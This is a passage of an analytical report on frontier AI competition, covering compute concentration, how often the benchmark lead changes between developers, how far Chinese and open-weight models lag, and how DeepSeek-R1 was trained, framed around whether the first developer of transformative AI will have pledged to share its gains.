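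But if the leader sped up because its AI had become good enough to do research, the follower should reach the same level four months later and speed up as well. In those four months, the leader makes 12 months of ordinary progress and the follower makes 4, so the gap in capability grows from 4 months of ordinary progress to 12. It stays at 12 while both move at triple speed, and the follower remains four calendar months behind. The gap reaches 28 months only if something holds the follower back for the whole year, such as a shortage of chips or ignorance of the leader's methods.

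Compute could also hold back the leader. AI researchers have to test ideas by training models, and thinking faster does not make an experiment run faster. If experiments took up half of all research time and AI could not shorten them, the leader could at most double its pace. The gap after a year would be 16 months rather than 28. More chips would relax this limit, but making them involves many companies. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect an intelligence explosion based on software alone to concentrate power in one company or country. They expect power to spread across many countries and industries if the explosion also involves designing and manufacturing chips.

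Leaks would also narrow the gap. Shulman notes that spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb. In the example, a follower that learned all of the leader's methods with a six-month delay would finish the year 18 months behind instead of 28. A follower that stole the leader's current model would catch up at once if it had enough chips to run the model.

Many people expect AI to resemble the industrial revolution, in which trade and theft spread new technology among competitors. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project might still win. If progress became ten times as fast, a one-year lead would be worth ten years of earlier progress, provided that copying did not speed up as much as invention. Within months, Kokotajlo found a serious flaw in one of his main arguments, which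 he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

If businesses adopt transformative AI slowly, being the first to build it matters less for who earns the profits. If they take three years to reorganise their work around a new system, a developer with a four-month lead will lose its monopoly before most of the money arrives. Slow adoption offers less protection against a leader that wants control, because the leader can use its AI for research or cyberattacks without customers.

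## How concentrated the leading group is, and how often its leader changes

Since March 2023, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held the top score on a prominent index of AI capabilities. With so few contenders, each company's decision about whether to pledge to share the gains matters a great deal. But they overtake each other so often that today's leader may well not be the first to develop transformative AI.

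### Revenue and capital

Revenue is more useful for comparing OpenAI and Anthropic than for comparing all the leading developers, because Google's and Meta's AI laboratories belong to companies that earn most of their money from advertising. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that after each company reached revenue of $1 billion a year, Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. If both had kept up that pace, Anthropic would have overtaken OpenAI by about the middle of 2026.

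After July 2025, Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to sevenfold a year, but it then picked up sharply. According to clawdbytes (2026), which summarises Epoch AI's research, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since passed OpenAI.

The two companies' spending on compute is also converging. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, about 42% of OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, the two would spend the same amount around 2028.

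Most of the capital behind this compute belongs to other companies. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' 2026 investment in AI at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none and rent what they use.

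The two developers with the strongest commitments therefore depend on compute rented from companies that have presumably made no such commitments. Some of these companies are also rivals. Anthropic rents chips from Google and, since 2026, from SpaceX, which owns xAI. If Google or SpaceX kept more of its chips for its own models when a contract ended, compute would move from a committed developer to an uncommitted one.

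### The effective number of contenders

Compute used is a better measure of the contest than compute owned, because a developer can train a model on rented chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading developers used in December 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

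The Herfindahl index combines such figures into one measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of the companies' shares. A monopoly scores 1, and an industry of many small companies scores close to 0.

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
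| Meta | 1.00 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| xAI | 0.62 | 10.0% | 0.010 |
| **Total** | **6.13** | **100%** | **0.222** |

If N companies had equal shares, the index would be 1/N. Dividing 1 by the index therefore gives an effective number of contenders, which here is 1/0.222, or about 4.5. The five developers are close to equal on this measure.

The estimates are rough, but that makes little difference to the result. Epoch AI puts Google DeepMind at 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a wide range mainly because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between the laboratory and its other businesses. Using the top of that range lowers the effective number only to 4.1. The choice of companies matters more. Counting only the three that have held the top score gives 2.9, while adding Chinese developers would raise the figure above 4.5.

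With so few contenders, the chance that the first developer will have promised to share its gains depends on a few companies' boards. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer's chance of building transformative AI first equals its share of this compute. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers with commitments, would have a combined 48% chance. That would rise to 74% if Google set aside shares for the public as OpenAI has done. If Anthropic instead abandoned its planned fund, the chance would fall to 28%. Either decision would change the total by at least 20 percentage points, compared with one point in an industry of 100 equal companies.

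The Herfindahl index can't show which company will win, because it depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on who holds them. If OpenAI and xAI exchanged all their compute, the index would still be 0.222, but the committed developers' share would fall from 48% to 29%.

Even a developer's share of compute is weak evidence of whether it has the best model. OpenAI probably used the most compute at the end of 2025, yet Google had the top-scoring model for part of November and December. Anthropic, which was third in compute, took the lead the following June. This may be partly because developers use their compute differently. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving its users, while Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training.

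### Who has led since GPT-4

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, so only the differences between scores mean anything. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point is worth nearly four weeks of progress.

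The table shows each change of leading developer since OpenAI released GPT-4. It doesn't count a leader replacing its own model with a better one as a change. The scores for September and November 2026 come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Lead began | Developer | Model that took the lead | Score | Days in the lead |
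|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 136.6 | 200 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 147.1 | 216 |
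| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | About 87 |
| Early September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | About 66 |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | Not over |

The lead has changed hands 11 times in under four years. The median lead lasted 84 days. The average was longer, about four months, because GPT-4 led for almost a year. Leads have not steadily shortened since then, as OpenAI has had three that lasted about six months or more.

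From GPT-4's release to 9 November 2026, OpenAI led for 81% of the time, Anthropic for 16% and Google for 3%. Every change of leader was to or from OpenAI. Epoch AI notes that every model to reach the top was American.

Counting models instead of developers makes the lead look less stable. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with the median one staying on top for about seven weeks. Epoch AI's scores also show 17 changes up to June 2026, but in eight of them OpenAI replaced one of its own models, which does not affect whether a pledge binds the leader.

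### How solid the record is

Several of these leads were too small to be sure of. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, although Epoch AI's 90% range for each model is more than six points wide. Claude Fable 5 took the lead from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in June 2026, but in another version of the data, published by Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 Pro is still ahead by 0.3 points.

Scores also change after a model's release as more test results arrive. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from an initial 166 to 169 by late October, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The table counts OpenAI as the leader during this tie. Epoch AI has since revised its method so it can estimate the chance that one model is better than another. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, so it is still somewhat uncertain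 which model is ahead.

Release dates can also give a misleading picture of who was ahead. Google's 16-day lead in spring 2025 began when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro and ended when OpenAI released o3. But OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, over three months before Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared. If the announced version was about as capable as the one OpenAI later released, OpenAI was ahead throughout those 16 days. Google's lead, one of only two by an uncommitted developer, may therefore reflect OpenAI's release schedule more than Google's progress.

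A different ranking put Google in the lead for a time, which Epoch AI's index doesn't show. On 4 September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second. Five days later the two were tied on 53 points. Linford (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops an AI index reshaped by hidden tests* that by the end of October Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first, with 59 points on a revised version of Artificial Analysis's index. By 17 November Claude Fable 5.2 was first, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

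From September to November, the lead on Artificial Analysis' index passed from committed developers to Google and back, while either OpenAI or Anthropic led Epoch AI's index throughout. It is hard to tell which index is right. The revision made 60% of the tests private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models to do well on them. But changing the tests also makes scores from before and after the revision difficult to compare, and Gemini 4 Carbon was only about a point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5.

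Rankings of the latest models also differed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on Epoch AI's index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but finds it weak at software engineering.

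That weakness could matter more than its overall rank. If leads widen because AI takes over AI research, the developer with the best programming model may gain more than the one with the highest average score. GPT-6 Astra had a similar weakness in September. Lee found that it led overall and set a record in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

### A developer that fell back and one that arrived late

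Meta nearly caught up with the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in July 2024, when its open-weight model Llama 3.1-405B scored 129.0, one point lower. Nine months later Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 133.0 when the top score was 144.6. An OpenAI model had scored higher than Maverick seven months before Maverick's release.

Meta has recovered only partly. Its Muse Spark model was six points behind in April 2026, and version 1.2 was seven points behind in August. Artificial Analysis rated Meta more favorably, ranking it third among developers in early September. A shortage of chips alone probably doesn't explain Meta's difficulty. At the end of 2025 it was using 84% as much compute as Anthropic, yet its best model on Epoch AI's list was still from that spring.

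xAI moved in the opposite direction, at least for a while. Musk founded it in 2023, and in December 2024 its Grok-2 was about six points behind the leader. Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, scored 146.9. That was only 0.6 points below OpenAI's o3-pro, well within the margin of error. A slightly better result would have put a third uncommitted leader in the table, for the four weeks until GPT-5 came out. By August 2026, however, Grok 4.6 was again six points behind.

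A company can thus fall from one point behind the leader to nearly twelve within a year, and a newcomer can come within a point of the lead in about two years. Neither Meta nor xAI has held the top score. But a list of likely winners drawn up in early 2023 would have left out xAI, which became a serious contender, and nobody could have asked it for a pledge then because it did not yet exist.

### Which changes of leader matter

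A change of leader matters here only if it replaces a developer that has committed to sharing the gains with one that hasn't, or the reverse. How many of the 11 changes did so depends on what counts as a commitment. The counts below apply each developer's present position to the whole period, although Anthropic announced its fund only in October 2026.

- If OpenAI and Anthropic both count as committed, four changes matter: Google took the lead twice and lost it twice.
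- If only OpenAI counts, because Anthropic controls its own fund, all 11 changes matter.
- If only a binding windfall contract counts, none of them matters, because no leader has signed one.

A simple model turns such changes into a probability. Let *a* be the yearly rate at which the lead passes from committed to uncommitted developers, and *b* the yearly rate at which it returns. Let *p* be the chance that an uncommitted developer leads at a given time. A committed developer then leads with probability 1 − *p*, so *p* rises at the rate *a*(1 − *p*) and falls at the rate *bp*. Together, these make it change at the rate *a* − (*a* + *b*)*p*. If a committed developer leads at the start, the chance of an uncommitted leader after *t* years is:

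*p*(*t*) = *a*/(*a* + *b*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *b*)*t*))

The fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) is the long-run share of time that uncommitted developers lead. The other factor starts at 0 and approaches 1 as it matters less who led first.

Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.6. On average, committed developers then keep the lead for five years before losing it to an uncommitted one, which keeps it for 20 months. The long-run share is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. After two years the other factor is 1 − e^(−1.6), or about 0.80, so the chance of an uncommitted leader is about 20%. The same rates give the following results for other periods and for cases where the leader is uncommitted at the start.

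| Years from now | Chance of an uncommitted leader, if the leader now is committed | The same chance, if the leader now is uncommitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 59% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 25% | 26% |

Today's leader is thus informative for a year or two on these assumptions, and almost irrelevant after five.

The rates of 0.2 and 0.6 are illustrative, and the record since 2023 suggests much higher ones. If OpenAI and Anthropic both count as committed, they have led for about 3.6 years and lost the lead to Google twice, so *a* is about 0.55. Google led for 39 days in total, so *b* is about 19. The chance of an uncommitted leader in two years is then 3%. If only OpenAI counts, *a* is about 2, *b* is about 6.6, and the chance is 23%.

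Whether the estimate is 3% or 23% depends almost entirely on whether Anthropic's planned fund counts as a commitment, which is a question about its governance rather than about technology. Making Anthropic's promise enforceable might therefore do more to improve these odds than forecasting the race more precisely.

### Where the model fails

The estimate of *a* is very uncertain because it rests on only two leads by Google. A standard 95% range for a rate estimated from two events runs from about 0.07 to 2 a year. If *b* stays at 19, the chance of an uncommitted leader could be below 1% or close to 10%. Dropping Google's disputed lead of spring 2025, or adding a narrow win for Grok 4, would also change the estimates considerably.

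Short leads on a public index may also be the wrong thing to count, because a developer that is ahead by one point for three weeks has little time to do anything its rivals can't soon copy. Leads large enough to decide who builds transformative AI first probably change hands less often, so rates as low as 0.2 and 0.6 are worth considering.

Google's share of time in the lead may understate its chance of developing transformative AI first. A developer will probably reach transformative AI by completing a new and better model, which is also how it takes the lead. From GPT-4 to June 2026, 18 models set a new top score. Google made two of them, or 11%, but held the lead for 3% of the time.

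The model also assumes that the rates stay constant. They may fall if being ahead starts to help a developer stay ahead. If all changes of leader stopped after one year, the chance in the example would stay at 14% instead of rising to 20%, because the committed leader would have less time to lose its place. The effect could differ between developers. Google owns far more compute than OpenAI or Anthropic, so it might be harder to dislodge once ahead. If uncommitted developers never gave up a lead (*b* = 0), the chance after two years would be 33%.

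Developers can also make or drop a promise to share the gains without any change in who leads. Google could make a pledge while it was behind, or Anthropic could cancel its fund while it was ahead. The formula leaves out both possibilities, and with so few contenders, either could matter more than the next change of leader.

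## How far Chinese and open-weight models are behind

Only American developers have held the top score since 2023, but several Chinese companies are close behind. In 2026, estimates of their lag ranged from about six weeks to nine months. None of these companies is known to have pledged to share the gains, so any chance they have of building transformative AI first lowers the probability that the first developer will have made such a pledge.

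### Two overlapping groups

Some researchers measure how far behind Chinese models are and others measure how far behind open-weight models are, but the best models in the two groups are mostly the same. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, says in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that most Chinese models "just happen to be open-weight".

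Chinese models and open-weight models are mostly the same group, with exceptions on both sides. Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models only through its own service, while OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some smaller models. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5 in August 2025, and it scored nine points lower than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Until mid-2024, Meta's Llama models also made the two groups differ. Since then, leaving out the American open-weight models has had almost no effect on the measured lag.

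How far Chinese models are behind affects who builds transformative AI first, and how far open-weight models are behind affects how long the first developer has the technology to itself. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, including people who aren't bound by any pledge to share the gains.

### Looking back and looking forward

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by scaling01 (2026), distinguishes two meanings of "behind". The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present ability. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability.

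The time since the leader was at the follower's current level equals the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level only if both improve at the same pace. Suppose a follower is eight points behind on some index, the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower gains 10. The leader was at the follower's level about seven months ago, but the follower will need almost ten months to reach the leader's current level. Most published figures measure the first period, since the second requires a forecast. They therefore understate the second whenever the leader is improving faster.

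### CAISI's method and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, uses a method from school examinations, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. CAISI (2026) gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. CAISI fits θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

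Under this formula, a model's odds of solving a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so a given gap in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor regardless of the task's difficulty.

CAISI scores models on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. In May 2026 it gave 800 points to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from that April, and 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 had roughly 12 times the odds of solving any given task, or 14 times under CAISI's later description of the scale, in which 400 points is a tenfold increase. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should solve it about 7% of the time.

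CAISI converts score gaps into months by plotting the leading models' scores against their release dates and fitting a straight line for each country. The Chinese line runs about eight months behind the American one. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites CAISI's chart as evidence of a widening gap, but CAISI says only that the American lead tends to be roughly eight months.

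The size of the gap varied greatly between tests.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 74% |
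| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models only two months old. But DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 about three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which is a good reason to trust its figure over one based on benchmarks the developer selected.

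### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, although the table has only one test each for cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek V4 did badly on those two tests, which carried 40% of the weight, compared with 22% in a simple average of the nine tests. CAISI ran only some of the cybersecurity tasks, so it estimated part of that score statistically.

CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), matched GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. But GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of DeepSeek V4 on seven of the eight tests that both models took, and seven points higher on the other, which tested hacking. The report included no test of abstract reasoning, so some of the apparent narrowing of the lag from eight months to six may come from the change of tests.

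A model's scores also depend on how testers run it. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and found that GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, acknowledges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it did not tune its set-up to each open-weight model, so it probably underestimates them slightly. It still found a lag of only four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

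*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) objects instead to the straight lines, arguing that progress comes in eras, each with its own benchmarks. At the start of an era, a closed developer makes a breakthrough and jumps ahead, and then others work out how it was done. OpenAI's o1-preview began the era of "reasoning" models in September 2024, and an open-weight model took 8.5 months to match it. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 after six months.

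Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras are little evidence for that trend, and the fall from 8.5 months to six is less than a third, not half. They also chose the benchmarks partly by taste. On their combined score, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beats Anthropic's Fable 5, but they still prefer Fable for their own work.

Their description of the cycle is more convincing than the halving. If it is right, CAISI's average understates the American lead just after a breakthrough and overstates it later. Transformative AI may well begin with a breakthrough, in which case the relevant lag is the longer one just after a breakthrough.

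### Why other estimates are shorter

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026, half of CAISI's figure. They trailed by an average of eight points on Epoch's index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, gaining eight points takes nearly seven months, so four months looks short. This may be partly because the top score rises in jumps, so the estimated lag depends on which releases one compares.

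The uncertainty about a single model can be as large as the whole disagreement over how far behind these models are. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level closed models had passed five months earlier. Epoch AI's 90% range for that score is 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of the range would put Kimi K2.6 more than eight months behind, while one at the top would make it better than any model generally available at the time.

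Much of the disagreement about the lag also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. One way to measure the lag is to count the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach the same benchmark score, such as 50% or 55%. Across 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, this method gave a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

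The most likely reason is contamination, where test questions get into a model's training data. Developers can also train models on tasks that closely resemble the public questions. But private tests are biased toward overstating the lag. Testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep the questions secret, and those servers sometimes run the models badly. OpenAI has also had access to problems from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have raised its scores. So the true lag is probably somewhat shorter than the private figure.

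It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. On both the private and the public tests, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and grew afterwards. That conflicts with Cloutier and colleagues' finding that the lag halved, and with UK AISI's results on hacking.

China looks closest when the gap is measured as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found that Chinese models were 9% behind American ones in May 2026 and 6% behind in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year.

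A percentage gap in test scores is a poor measure of how many months behind a model is, because it depends on how hard the tests are. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 are eight months apart, but in CAISI's results DeepSeek V4's average score was 2% below GPT-5.5's on the three mathematics tests, 17% below on all nine tests, and 46% below on the three where it did worst. Once the leader scores close to 100%, a follower can narrow the gap just by getting better at easy questions.

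All of these estimates compare models that developers have released, or at least announced. Anthropic's staff had access to its Mythos Preview model by 24 February 2026, as scaling01 notes, but the company did not release the closely related Fable 5 to the public until 9 June. If Chinese developers release their models as soon as they finish them, a delay of that length would mean that a six-month lag between releases is a lag of nine and a half months between finished models. An earlier model, GPT-4, finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

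### Kimi K3

In July 2026 a Chinese model seemed for a few days to have closed the gap. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights eleven days later. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, placed it first in front-end coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see), ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said America's commanding lead was gone.

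Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and that none tested hacking, biology or the use of very long documents. The benchmarks also included little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

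The lag therefore depended on the index. On Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more than half of its weight to agents and short coding problems, scaling01 estimated that K3 was about a month and a half behind. On Epoch AI's index, K3's preliminary score of 155.5 put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. scaling01 expected Moonshot and Z.ai to match Mythos Preview almost nine months after its announcement.

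A week after the release, the British and American governments published the results of hacking tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test gave the models 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome, and asked them to build working attacks. K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, but the leading models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws.

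In the other test, the models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models in earlier tests did so in six and seven.

These results are strong evidence that K3 had not caught up in hacking, but they have limits. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so those models' scores reflect what the developers have rather than what the public can use. The testers judged K3's overall hacking ability from a single test, the one with the V8 flaws. They also limited each attempt on the network to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. K3 uses a lot of tokens and might have got further with a higher limit.

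After the tests, McGuire put K3 about six months behind in hacking, and China as a whole six to eight months behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 was at least four months behind overall and most likely six. Six months is a reasonable estimate for July 2026. It fits the broad tests better than the coding rankings do, and coding rankings are easier to train for.

### Estimates since October 2026

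*China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap had fallen to about 3% by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University in Beijing put China two to three months behind. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, agreed that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic abilities but said they were weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. CAISI's table shows much the same pattern.

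In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed the planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The article's sources blamed better American safeguards against distillation (training one model on a stronger model's answers) and expected new limits on access to American chips to cause further delay. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, but it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses its computing power abroad. Its next model, Kimi K4, may not appear until mid-2027, as 陳 (2026) reports in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*.

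Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned the next day that the lag could reach nine months. That figure is plausible, although it is not a measurement. While the leader keeps improving, a follower's lag grows by a month for every month in which it releases nothing better. If a developer is five months behind at each release and releases every six months, its lag ranges from five to eleven months and averages eight. If it releases once a year, the average rises to eleven months and the maximum to seventeen.

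Kimi K3's estimated score on Epoch AI's index was about level with that of an OpenAI model from early February 2026, so K3 was about nine months behind when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Fable 5.2 scored 174, more than 18 points higher than K3. At the pace that scaling01 measured for Moonshot, 13.8 points a year, closing that gap would take about 16 months. Both estimates are rough, because K3's score was preliminary and Epoch AI has since revised its method. They also leave out newer Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.4, so China may be closer than K3 alone suggests.

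### If transformative AI arrives soon, or in ten years

A lag of four to nine months gives the American developers a good chance of being first if transformative AI is only a year or two away, but it is much weaker evidence of who would be first if the race lasts ten years.

As a rough model, suppose the lag drifts up and down at random, and neither side has a lasting advantage. Suppose also that the typical change (the standard deviation) after one year is four months. That figure is invented, though UK AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell by two or three months in about a year. Random changes partly cancel out, so after *t* years the typical change is 4√*t* months. If the changes follow a bell curve, the follower has these chances of being ahead:

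| Lag today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 16% | 24% | 38% |
| 6 months | 7% | 14% | 32% |
| 9 months | 1% | 6% | 24% |

If transformative AI is a year away, the dispute over how to measure the lag matters, because a follower four months behind has a 16% chance of being ahead by then, while one nine months behind has about a 1% chance. The American developers' unreleased models move the estimate towards 1%. A developer that is behind on public tests could still be first if the decisive step came from a kind of AI that those tests don't measure.

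Over ten years, the same difference in today's lag changes the chance only from 38% to 24%. A lasting advantage in chips, talent or money would then matter more than a few months' lead in 2026. A follower that gained one month a year on the leader would close a nine-month lag in nine years.

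## Whether a developer that is behind can overtake

Imitation can bring a follower close to the leader, because the leader has already found out which methods work. To overtake, the follower has to reach a level that nobody has reached, and imitation can't take it there. Only overtaking changes which developer finishes first, and so whether a pledge binds the winner. If a developer that has pledged to share the gains is ahead, an uncommitted follower that cuts its lag from eight months to one still comes second.

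### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known case of a developer catching up is DeepSeek, which released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. R1 came only a month after the version of OpenAI's o1 that DeepSeek compared it with, as Lockwood points out in *DeepSeek R1*. DeepSeek reported results for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six. Epoch AI thought o1 was probably still a little better overall, since developers tend to publish the scores that suit them.

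DeepSeek was further behind than the one-month interval suggests. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, and had presumably been working on it for some time. According to Cloutier and colleagues, no open-weight model matched that preview until late May 2025, when DeepSeek released an improved R1.

DeepSeek started from V3, a general model it had released in December 2024, and taught it to reason by trial and error (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored them, mainly on whether the final answer was correct. Training then made the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average. The the strength of the adjustment for each answer is A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation), where r is the answer's score. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest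 score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The model's first version needed no human examples of reasoning, and its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Most of that went into V3, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3. Epoch AI's figure for o1 is ten times as high as for R1, at 4 × 10^25, but it calls this a speculative guess. The figure assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little compute afterwards.

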